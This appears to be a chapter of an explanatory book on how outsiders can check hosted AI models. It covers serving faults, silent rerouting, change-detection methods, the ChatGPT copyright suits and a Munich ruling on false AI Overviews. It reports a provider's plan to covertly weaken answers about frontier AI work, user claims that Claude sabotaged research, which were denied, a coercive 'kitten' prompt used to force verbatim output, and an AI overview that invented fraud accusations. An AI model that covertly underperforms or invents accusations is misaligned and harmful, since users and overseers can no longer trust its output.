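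Error bars account for chance variation in the questions or the runs, but not for the effect of the serving configuration. Suppose one company's model would answer 80% of a test correctly under ideal settings, but its endpoint limits the reasoning and preserves only 95% of that accuracy, so it scores 76%. A competitor's model, served without loss, scores 78% and ranks above it. Running the test more times would only make the 76% estimate more precise. Among hosts of gpt-oss-120b, losses of 5% or more are common, and many models with adjacent ranks in a league table differ by less than that.

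The 76% score is the right figure for a customer who will use the same endpoint with the same settings, at least until the provider changes something. It does not show which company has built the better model. The publisher of a league table can run a reference deployment of an open-weight model and report both scores, but for a closed model it can report only how the service scored on the day of the test.

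## Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

A provider can accidentally make a closed model's service worse from one day to the next. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software degraded some of Claude's answers. Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and published its explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on 17 September. The postmortem is unusually detailed for a closed provider, and it shows how hard such faults are to find, even for the company that owns the servers.

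### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium) and sells it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The faults struck different models, chips and sales channels at different times:

| Fault | Models | Dates | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | Lower quality, with no obvious sign |
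| TPU servers gave high probability to absurd tokens | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| TPU servers lost the most probable token | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) to 4 September for Haiku and 12 September for Opus | A less likely word in place of the best one |

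The wrong servers in the first row were those Anthropic had set up for requests of up to a million tokens. At first they received 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent them more of the ordinary requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. On Bedrock it never exceeded 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. A buyer who compared the three channels that weekend might have concluded that Anthropic served Sonnet 4 worse than Bedrock or Vertex AI did.

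About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect that many users because each user sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The requests were not independent, however, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

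Anthropic first told customers, in a status notice in early September, that the misrouting affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (quoted in Willison, 2025). That may be right as an average over the month, but nobody could have inferred from it that the share peaked at 16% or that 30% of Claude Code users were affected. Anthropic has published no percentages for the other two faults.

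### How the most probable token disappeared

Claude's serving software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and samples from those. Sorting all the probabilities takes time because the model is spread over tens of chips, so Anthropic used an approximate "top-k" routine, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make small mistakes among the least probable of those.

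In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the best token at temperature zero. The model computes probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processor works natively in 32 bits, and the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted only some steps to 32 bits. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable. For example, if one step finds a highest probability of 0.4012, another might round the same number to 0.4004. Software that keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4012 would then drop the best token. Anthropic added a workaround.

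In August 2025 Anthropic deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, this one in the approximate top-k routine. At certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, the routine returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. In the earlier example of the refund assistant at temperature 1, dropping "look up the order" would leave a 55.6% chance of escalating, a 39.1% chance of asking for clarification and a 5.3% chance of denying the refund, nearly three times what it should be.

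The fault depended on the batch size, which varied with server load, and on which operations ran just before or after. It also depended on whether debugging tools were on, so investigating the fault could make it disappear. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, so it does not know whether Sonnet 4 customers were affected. It withdrew the new code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution.

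### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the causes

Anthropic's benchmarks did not show the decline. The company blames noisy evaluations and says Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark could easily miss a fault this rare. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally gets 80% of a test right and every misrouted request fails, which is surely too pessimistic. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls to 79.4%, but the margin of error on a 500-question test is 3.5 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, Anthropic would have needed about 61,000 questions before the change and as many after it.

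If 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall to 67% on the same assumption, and 500 questions would be plenty to detect the drop. But this works only if the questions pass through the faulty routing. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors, which suggests that its earlier tests mostly bypassed those systems.

The complaints were also confusing because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which together looked like random deterioration. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with a routine load-balancing change made the same day. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. These rules protect customers, but they prevented engineers from reading many of the bad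 answers they needed to see.

Anthropic also had to answer the suspicion that it was deliberately degrading Claude to save computing power. It wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The three faults are consistent with this, but customers had only the company's word for it. If Claude's answers had been repeatable, Anthropic could have replayed the request behind any answer a customer submitted on a copy known to be sound, and compared the two answers token by token. A match would have settled the complaint within minutes, and a mismatch would have pointed to the faulty server. When output varies, however, two sound servers can also produce a mismatch. An honest provider therefore loses its quickest way to clear itself and a very good way to find its own bugs.

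OpenAI had the same difficulty a few weeks later, when users reported that its programming tool Codex had got worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes how the company moved its staff onto the same set-up as customers, removed more than 60 software switches and assigned a squad to investigate full-time for a week. They found slightly weaker results on some older hardware, poorer work after repeated summaries of long conversations, and a sampling bug that made answers change language mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions, but no single large cause. This account is probably true, but a user convinced that OpenAI had swapped the model would have no reason to change his mind.

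Anthropic replaced the approximate routine with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient, and moved some other steps to 32-bit precision. It added checks for unexpected characters in model output before new code goes live, wrote evaluations that better separate working set-ups from broken ones, and began building tools to investigate complaints without weakening privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers. These measures help Anthropic notice faults sooner but don't let outsiders check for faults themselves.

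### Quality drops and rerouting in 2026

The better evaluations did not prevent a repetition. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another month of complaints to three changes in its products, none of which touched the API:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It explained this in a dialog box, and reversed it on 7 April after complaints.
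- On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

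Anthropic again found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problem. It published the full explanation on 23 April and reset subscribers' usage limits.

Other cases involved a deliberate switch. In February 2026, a user who had chosen OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that the service had suddenly become slower and different. He turned on logging, and the log he posted in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 as the model that answered. OpenAI was rerouting accounts whose activity looked like a possible cybersecurity risk. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, this affected a very small portion of traffic and users would be notified when it happened, but at that point only an alpha version of the command-line tool showed the notices. Under OpenAI's terms, as quoted in the forum thread *Introducing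 GPT-5.3-Codex*, API customers were to get an error instead, so they would know that the chosen model had not answered.

*DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that DeepSeek announced around 10 September that, from 14 September, it would send requests for V4 Pro to the smaller V4.1 Flash and charge Flash's lower price. Customers who had tested their products on V4 Pro had only about four days to test them on another model. Programs left unchanged would still request "deepseek-v4-pro" but get responses from Flash.

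Anthropic went furthest in June 2026, when it stated in the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5, a document of safety disclosures, that it would, without telling the user, weaken answers to requests about developing frontier AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic would alter the prompt, steer the model's internal computation or apply a small retrained add-on, rather than hand the request to another model. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, pointed out that after a bad answer he could not know whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was insoluble or the restriction had taken effect.

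Anthropic estimated that its hidden capability limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers objected loudly, and that within about a day the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Anthropic's reasoning, as reproduced in Willison (2026), was that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. Flagged requests would now fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and API customers would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic's original argument about safeguards is reasonable, but the concealment could work only because customers already expect a hosted model to give a poor answer occasionally.

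The episode damaged Anthropic's credibility. In November 2026, users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, particularly AI research. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's, Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied that Claude was not trained to sabotage work and sometimes makes mistakes. He acknowledged that Anthropic had limited version 5.2's ability to do AI research, but said this did not covertly undermine anyone's work. Some users offered Claude's own admissions as proof of sabotage. Drew Breunig, a software founder, answered that questioning a model proves nothing, since models nearly always apologise, even when they were right. A test might show that the newer model does worse at research, which Anthropic has already said, but it would not show why any particular answer was bad.

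### Tracking the probability of one token

An outsider who wants to notice changes has to test often, which rules out large benchmarks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap test. It uses the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which some endpoints return with each output token. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token and ignore which token comes back. Random sampling does not affect the probabilities, so only numerical noise remains, and the researchers reduce it by repeating the request and averaging.

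Suppose an auditor collects ten responses in one week and ten in the next, and that the refund assistant's four actions are the tokens on offer:

| | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, first week | −0.45 | −1.60 | −1.95 | −3.95 |
| Average log-probability, second week | −0.48 | −1.55 | −1.91 | −3.87 |
| Difference | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The average difference is 0.05. To test whether noise could explain it, the auditor shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups of ten, recalculates the difference and repeats this many times. If hardly any shuffle gives 0.05 or more, something has changed. The look-up action's probability has moved only from about 64% to 62%, too small a change to notice from reading the answers.

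The researchers tried this on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. When they tested an altered copy and the unaltered model, the altered copy gave the larger difference 91.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 87.8% for an algebra benchmark and 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' character-matching test. The method could often detect a single step of further training on one example, but a lighter form of training, which changes the weights far less, was hard to detect with any method. At GPT-4.1's prices, running the method hourly would cost 14 cents a year, against $146 for character matching and $332 for the algebra questions.

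They then monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, or roughly one change per endpoint per year, compared with one in nearly four years for closed models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. The researchers counted only very large jumps, so they probably missed smaller changes. They also had no way to confirm the changes they found. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

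The method works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. In late 2025, 164 of the 710 endpoints available to the researchers through OpenRouter returned them. These included all of xAI's models, several of OpenAI's, such as the GPT-4.1 series, and many copies of open-weight models. OpenAI's newest models no longer return log-probabilities, so customers cannot track them this way. Anthropic was not among the ten providers the researchers tracked.

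### Using near-ties to detect a change from text

In February 2026, the same group described B3IT, a method that needs only the text an endpoint returns (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). B3IT looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At temperature zero, numerical noise decides between them, so the endpoint sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. After even a tiny change to the model, one token usually becomes clearly more likely, and the endpoint returns it every time.

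The auditor finds such prompts by sending very short ones three times each and keeping those that get different answers. She samples five of them 50 times each for reference. In every later check, she sends the same five prompts three times each. The check relies on the random variation that spoils other tests. If the two tied tokens are still equally likely, all three answers to a prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time, and this will happen for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. Agreement on all five is therefore strong evidence of a change.

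On altered copies of nine small models, the method did nearly as well as log-probability tracking, at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing text-only method cost $67 to come close. The researchers also followed 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which says that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Customers who hadn't read the changelog could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed.

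B3IT requires a temperature at or near zero, which several leading closed models no longer accept. It also requires the first word that the model writes, which hidden reasoning made unavailable on Amazon's endpoints for the two gpt-oss models. The researchers chose cheap endpoints, so they have not shown that the method works on the most expensive models.

Neither method would have been well suited to Anthropic's faults of August 2025, even if Claude had returned probabilities, because both are meant to detect a lasting shift that affects every request. If an auditor had sent one request an hour from 5 to 28 August, about five of the 576 would have been misrouted, too few to noticeably change an average. The top-k bug took effect after the model had computed its probabilities, so those could have looked normal. If the bug dropped one of two tied tokens, the model would return the other, which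 the auditor also expects. An auditor would have done better with a simpler check, asking repeatedly for a word that the model is almost certain to give and counting the failures. If the bug had spoiled 1% of such requests, 300 requests would have had a 95% chance of exposing it.

### What backend labels can show

Customers could easily check a label on every answer. The best-known example is OpenAI's system fingerprint, which changes when the company alters its set-up. If Anthropic had labelled each answer with its server configuration in August 2025, the misrouted answers would have had a different label from the rest, and customers could have compared the two groups. A new label would also have appeared on the day Anthropic deployed the faulty TPU code, when the strange characters began.

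But quality can change while the label stays the same. The top-k bug appeared and disappeared with the batch size, although the software did not change. The provider also decides what the label covers. Model names have been useful when providers filled them in truthfully, as in the Codex user's log. The Taiwanese news report *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (蕃新聞, 2026) describes the same for Fable 5, where the response names Opus 4.8 if that model answered. But under Anthropic's original policy of June 2026, Fable 5 would have written the weakened answers itself, so the correct model name would not have shown that they were weakened.

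## Proving what ChatGPT reproduces, in the New York Times and GEMA lawsuits

A publisher that suspects a chatbot of copying can ask it for an article and save the answer. If the answer repeats the article, the provider can reply that the result is rare and only unusual prompting could have produced it. That may be true, because the saved answer shows that the model can reproduce the article but not how often it does so for ordinary users. Only the provider has the output logs needed to measure that.

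The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Other publishers, including the Daily News, the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), The Intercept and Ziff Davis, also sued, and a federal court in New York is handling their cases together. They accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles without permission, and say that ChatGPT "regurgitates" those articles to users who haven't paid for them. In Munich, the German music collecting society GEMA sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA won in November 2025 using ChatGPT answers its own lawyers had collected, while the publishers in the New York case spent about two years fighting to obtain OpenAI's logs.

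### How the publishers obtained their examples

The Times attached examples of copied articles to its complaint. In a June 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had hired experts to manipulate its services into producing snippets. In one of CIR's prompts, the tester threatened to murder a kitten and trigger thermonuclear war unless the model completed articles word for word. OpenAI also quoted a concession from a September 2024 hearing that the Times's examples do not reflect "how your average user is using ChatGPT". OpenAI calls the publishers' method "forced regurgitation" in its timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

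The publishers reply that OpenAI had much better evidence of ordinary use and withheld it. In a joint motion of July 2026, they say they asked for the logs in the first half of 2024 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). By then OpenAI had collected tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations for an internal project called Giraffe, and it had searched its API logs for the Times's examples soon after the complaint. The publishers find this hard to reconcile with the company's public description of regurgitation as "a rare bug".

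The threat in the kitten prompt contains none of the article's wording, so if the model completes the article, the words come from its training, from text included elsewhere in the prompt, or from a web page it has just opened. But the result doesn't show what ChatGPT tells an ordinary user who asks about the news.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI preserve all its logs. In her *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) recounts that refusal and then requires the company to keep all logs it would otherwise delete. The publishers had argued that people who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall are more likely to delete their conversations, so the surviving logs would contain too few copied articles. OpenAI objected that nobody had offered evidence for this. Later in 2025 the company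 regained the right to honour users' deletions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2025 | Publishers propose a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations |
| June to August 2025 | OpenAI offers 20 million; the publishers ask the court for 120 million, then accept 20 million |
| 10 November 2025 | Judge Wang orders OpenAI to hand over all 20 million, with identifying details removed |
| Early December 2025 | She refuses to reconsider |
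| 5 January 2026 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds her order |
| 9 March 2026 | Judge Wang orders OpenAI to produce 88 million older conversations |
| 9 July 2026 | Publishers ask the court to sanction OpenAI |
| 4 September 2026 | OpenAI asks Judge Stein to decide the case in its favour without a trial |

The two sides had agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations, but OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations about the publishers' work. Judge Wang found that OpenAI had not explained why removing names and restricting access would fail to protect users. She also cited a case in which music publishers received five million records from Anthropic, but OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered them.

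When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she replied that the company had spent time and money removing identifying details from all 20 million conversations, which made little sense if it had always meant to hand over a fraction. She wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind or done the work as a tactic or for some undisclosed reason, and that neither reflected well on it. Judge Stein added that no case law required a court to order the least burdensome form of disclosure. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that his ruling upheld the rejection of OpenAI's proposal to search the conversations first.

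### What the logs contain that a new test cannot

A publisher who reruns a prompt today tests the current model and filters with a question the publisher chose. The logs contain what real users asked and the answers they received at the time. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, so nobody there can repeat a user's question from 2023 in the same product. In a lawsuit, experts may get access to older models, as some of the publishers' experts did, but they would still have to guess what users had typed.

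According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the 88 million older conversations date from before OpenAI introduced a filter that blocks regurgitated books and articles. A test run with that filter in place could find no copied articles even if the unfiltered model had copied them every day. The older logs don't include answers for which ChatGPT searched the web, so for those the publishers depend mainly on the 20 million newer conversations.

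Running a new test is still a better way to find out what a model can do than searching its logs. If no user ever asked for a given article, the logs can't show that the model had memorised it.

### Twenty-four instances

In its November 2025 objection, OpenAI (2025) told Judge Stein that the publishers concede more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations are unrelated to their claims, which leaves fewer than 2,000. This concession was an estimate the publishers made before anyone had searched the sample. They expected 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200.

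So small a share does not make the sample useless for estimating a rate. For a rare event in a large random sample, the precision depends almost entirely on how many instances turn up:

95% confidence interval ≈ count ± 1.96 × √count

With 2,000 instances the margin is 88 either way, or about 4%. With few instances an exact calculation gives a slightly lopsided interval, as in the last row:

| Instances in 20 million conversations | Rate | 95% confidence interval for the count | Same rate in 10 billion conversations |
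|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 1,912 to 2,088 | About 1 million |
| 200 | 0.001% | 172 to 228 | About 100,000 |
| 24 | 0.00012% | 15 to 36 | About 12,000 |

The last row shows what OpenAI's expert found when he searched the sample for verbatim copies, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI reports that the experts for the Times and the Daily News found nearly the same rate, 0.00011%. It gives a rate of 0.000002% for The Intercept's expert. That would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so that expert must have used a different set of logs or counted something else. The longest copied passages that OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words long.

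This is good evidence, in OpenAI's favor, that few users read whole articles through ChatGPT. But OpenAI also has to give up part of its earlier position. In June 2025 it wrote that there was no evidence of anyone but the publishers even trying to get their content from ChatGPT, and fifteen months later it reported 24 verbatim copies in real conversations. At the same rate, the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI keeps would contain tens of thousands of copied passages, most of them presumably a sentence or two long.

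The rate of copying also depends on which conversations are counted. ChatGPT copied text verbatim in 24 of the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, but most of those conversations are about recipes, code and homework, where no newspaper article could appear. If the publishers were right to forecast 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations, the rate among those was 2% to 12%. A court that wants to know how much ChatGPT harms newspapers might care more about the rate across all conversations, since it can be used to estimate the total number of copies. The rate among relevant conversations is closer to what someone who asks ChatGPT about a Times article would experience.

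A sample of this size can't show much about any particular article. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works in dispute at 10.8 million, more than one for every two conversations in the sample. If ChatGPT had reproduced one article 100 times in 10 billion conversations, a sample of 20 million would have an 82% chance of missing every instance. The sample also couldn't show much about changes over time. If 24 instances were spread over two years, they would average one a month, and more than a third of months would contain none by chance. At the same rate, the 120 million conversations that the publishers first asked the court for would have contained about 144 instances, enough to compare one period or model with another.

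OpenAI's expert also ran new prompts, asking the disputed models about 710 randomly chosen works, and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers. Because there were about 96 answers for each work, this is weaker evidence than 68,000 answers about different works would be. If ordinary prompts could draw copied text from 0.4% of all the works, or about 43,000 of them, a random 710 would still have a 6% chance of including none of those works.

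The publishers' experts ran more than 250 million prompts, using models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot get. OpenAI says they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each, which is fewer than 44 words of a 1,000-word article.

### Missing and redacted conversations

All these figures depend on the sample being random, which the publishers dispute. They say OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected, half because it had deleted the originals and half because of a processing error. The one exact figure they give for the error, 731,402 conversations, is 3.7% of 20 million, so the true total may be nearer 9%. The two million missing conversations would have doubled the count of 24 only if they had contained about 11 times as many verbatim copies per conversation as the rest. That is possible if users really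 do delete what they have copied, but the replacements alone are unlikely to have hidden large-scale regurgitation.

Conversations that OpenAI deleted before the publishers made their selection are a bigger unknown. They include "temporary" chats and those that users erased. To test the cover-their-tracks theory directly, Judge Wang had ordered a comparison of conversations marked for deletion with those that OpenAI retained. The publishers describe the outcome in their motion, but it is redacted in the public version.

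The redactions could also have lowered the count. OpenAI's first delivery, in December 2025, contained 19 billion redactions, more than 1,200 for each of the 15.4 million conversations that Judge Wang mentioned. She called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a cleaner version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers say it still hid many of their names and web addresses, so a search for those would miss some conversations. A search for the articles' wording would be less affected.

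The publishers and OpenAI also dispute whether the company could have searched its logs all along. In May 2025 OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, declared that it had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. In April 2026, according to the publishers, he testified that OpenAI had already stripped identifying details from 78 million conversations by June 2023 and had tools to search them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the Times's lead counsel accusing OpenAI of lying to the court. Much of the testimony is secret. The two statements could be partly compatible, since searching a prepared set of 78 million conversations is much easier than searching tens of billions in compressed storage. But the publishers would have had good reason to ask for the prepared set first if they had known what it contained.

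The publishers now want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. The uncertainty about the missing data would then count against OpenAI, which lost it. OpenAI responded on 14 August that the publishers are presenting routine practice in a hard-fought case as misconduct, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). OpenAI's timeline, which runs to the end of October, lists no decision on the motion, though OpenAI chooses what to list. As of early November 2026, Judge Stein had not yet ruled on whether the case needs a trial.

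### The users who are not in court

OpenAI's privacy objection deserves to be taken seriously. People use ChatGPT to write to a partner, understand an illness or ask about their immigration status. Those whose conversations ended up in the sample were not parties to the lawsuit, and no one asked for their consent. Many had relied on OpenAI's promise to erase deleted conversations within 30 days, which the May 2025 order suspended. According to OpenAI's (2025) updated objection that December, the court ordered it to give the 20 million conversations to the authors in a parallel class action as well as to the newspapers.

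Removing names offers limited protection. In 2006, AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. A long conversation usually reveals more than a list of searches. The Times itself claims journalists' privilege over the logs of ChatExplorer, its in-house tool built on OpenAI's models.

OpenAI also had some precedent on its side. In *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, an insider-trading case, a federal appeals court had overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations before the relevant ones had been picked out, and had held that restricting access to them was not enough protection. Judge Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy claim than people whose phones the government had tapped, because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business.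 This is true, but many users would probably be surprised that it makes their conversations available to a newspaper's lawyers.

OpenAI's alternative would have reduced the number of conversations disclosed from 20 million to perhaps 2,000, but it relied on search terms. A copied paragraph may not contain the newspaper's name, so a search for "New York Times" could miss the answers at issue. A computer could instead compare every answer with the text of the articles and pass on only the matches. To estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, the publishers need to know how many unrelated conversations there are, but they don't need to read them. A neutral expert could have run this comparison on OpenAI's servers, but both sides would have had to trust the expert and the completeness of the logs, and little trust remained by late 2025.

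### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT questions that any fan might ask about songs including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken": what the lyrics were, who wrote them, and what the chorus and first and second verses were. The lawyers used GPT-4 and customised versions of GPT-4o with web search switched off, so ChatGPT could not have looked the lyrics up online. Neither side disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data.

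LG München I's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records OpenAI's defence. OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the answers by trying its prompts repeatedly and by telling the customised versions that they were experts who knew all lyrics. It also argued that the answers were inconsistent, and that nearly all contained mistakes and were therefore inventions rather than copies.

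GEMA answered that the model always computes the same probabilities for the same input, and that the variation comes from random sampling, which OpenAI chose to add. The first claim is not quite right, because rounding errors vary with server load and slightly change the probabilities. But these changes are much too small to matter when one token is almost certain, and GEMA argued that the tokens of a memorised lyric often have probabilities close to 100%.

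A model that has memorised a song can still be expected to make mistakes. If a lyric has 300 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, the chance of a flawless copy is only about 5%. At 99.9% per token, it is 74%. The model can therefore get a word wrong in most of its answers, and these mistakes are not evidence that it is making up the rest.

Coincidence can't explain long matches. Even if a model that had never seen a lyric could guess each token correctly half the time, a generous assumption, it would get 50 in a row right only about once in a quadrillion attempts. The Munich court did not make this calculation, but it ruled out coincidence because of the length and complexity of the lyrics, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). It left open how memorisation works in detail. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised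 reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court also rejected the objection that ChatGPT's answers are not always identical.

The court held OpenAI responsible because the company controls what its chatbot writes. OpenAI selected the training data, built the models and runs them. An operator can lose that control to a user who provokes an answer, but the court did not regard simple questions of this kind as provocation. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, whether exactly or in altered form, to pay damages, and to disclose how extensively it has used the lyrics since ChatGPT's launch. The Munich court found infringement before OpenAI had to disclose its extent, whereas the publishers in New York needed OpenAI's records to argue about infringement.

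The ruling is not final. The official Bavarian database lists an appeal before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, with no date for a decision. GEMA can enforce most of the judgment in the meantime if it provides security.

### When variation helps the defendant

Variation in ChatGPT's answers helps OpenAI in New York because the case there depends partly on how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. OpenAI relies on fair use, and American courts weighing that defence consider, among other things, the effect on the market for the original. A newspaper is very unlikely to lose subscribers over an answer that one user in a million receives. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a Californian case that Taylor Wessing compares with GEMA's, the plaintiffs' expert could not get Meta's models to reproduce more than about 50 words of a book, even with adversarial prompts, and the judge treated regurgitation as a matter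 of market harm.

Variation in ChatGPT's output did not help OpenAI in Munich, where GEMA had to show that the model contained the lyrics. One long match is enough to show this, even if many other attempts fail. Random sampling even strengthens the inference, because it makes exact copies less likely, so a long one is harder to explain without memorisation. But the claimant still needs a match. Getty Images lost a comparable argument against Stability AI in London a week before GEMA won, and the judge noted that she had no evidence of any memorised work.

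Rare answers are different from provoked answers, although OpenAI's lawyers tend to mention them together. If a plain request for a lyric produces a full copy 1% of the time, a lawyer who asks 100 times will probably get one. The lawyer has not provoked it in any useful sense, because an ordinary user might send the same request. The kitten prompt, by contrast, might work every time and still be no evidence of what ordinary users see.

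However, the lawyer would mislead the court by submitting the one copy without mentioning the 99 failures. GEMA also filed screenshots of its further queries, and OpenAI used the exhibits to argue that the answers were inconsistent. GEMA could have avoided this objection by filing only its successes, but the further screenshots let the judges see how much the answers varied.

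## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Unlike GEMA, which could show its judges a lyric and a copy of it, a company that complains of a false answer about itself has no fixed original to point to. The service may also have stopped giving that answer before a judge sees it. This happened to two Munich publishers who objected to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a model writes above the search results. The overviews had changed by the time the Munich Regional Court decided the case on 28 May 2026, and Google argued that the publishers therefore had nothing left to fear. The court granted most of the injunction anyway (LG München I, 2026).

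### One search, several answers

The first publisher runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and has 12 imprints. The second belongs to it and publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When somebody typed the shop's name into Google, the autocomplete function suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", the German for a scam. Searches for the two together led to this sequence in 2026:

| Date | Event |
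|---|---|
| 20 January | The overview answers "Yes": the shop is known for dubious practices, has links to two other firms, lures customers into subscription traps and often changes its name |
| 26 January | A differently worded "Yes" adds bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many customers can't remember |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyers send a warning letter; Google refers them to an online form, which they fill in |
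| 10 February | A new search produces a text that is similar in its main points |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information |
| Later | The overview tells readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts |

The publishers had nothing to do with the other firms. They filed a sworn statement saying so, and Google offered no evidence against it. Both January overviews cited a law firm's warning as a source, but the warning does not mention the publishers. The model had apparently merged several companies into one.

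The wording changed each time, but the false accusations recurred. If only one search in ten had produced them, the chance of their appearing in both the 26 January and 10 February searches would have been 1 in 100. The errors were therefore probably common, unless the publishers ran many other searches that they did not file.

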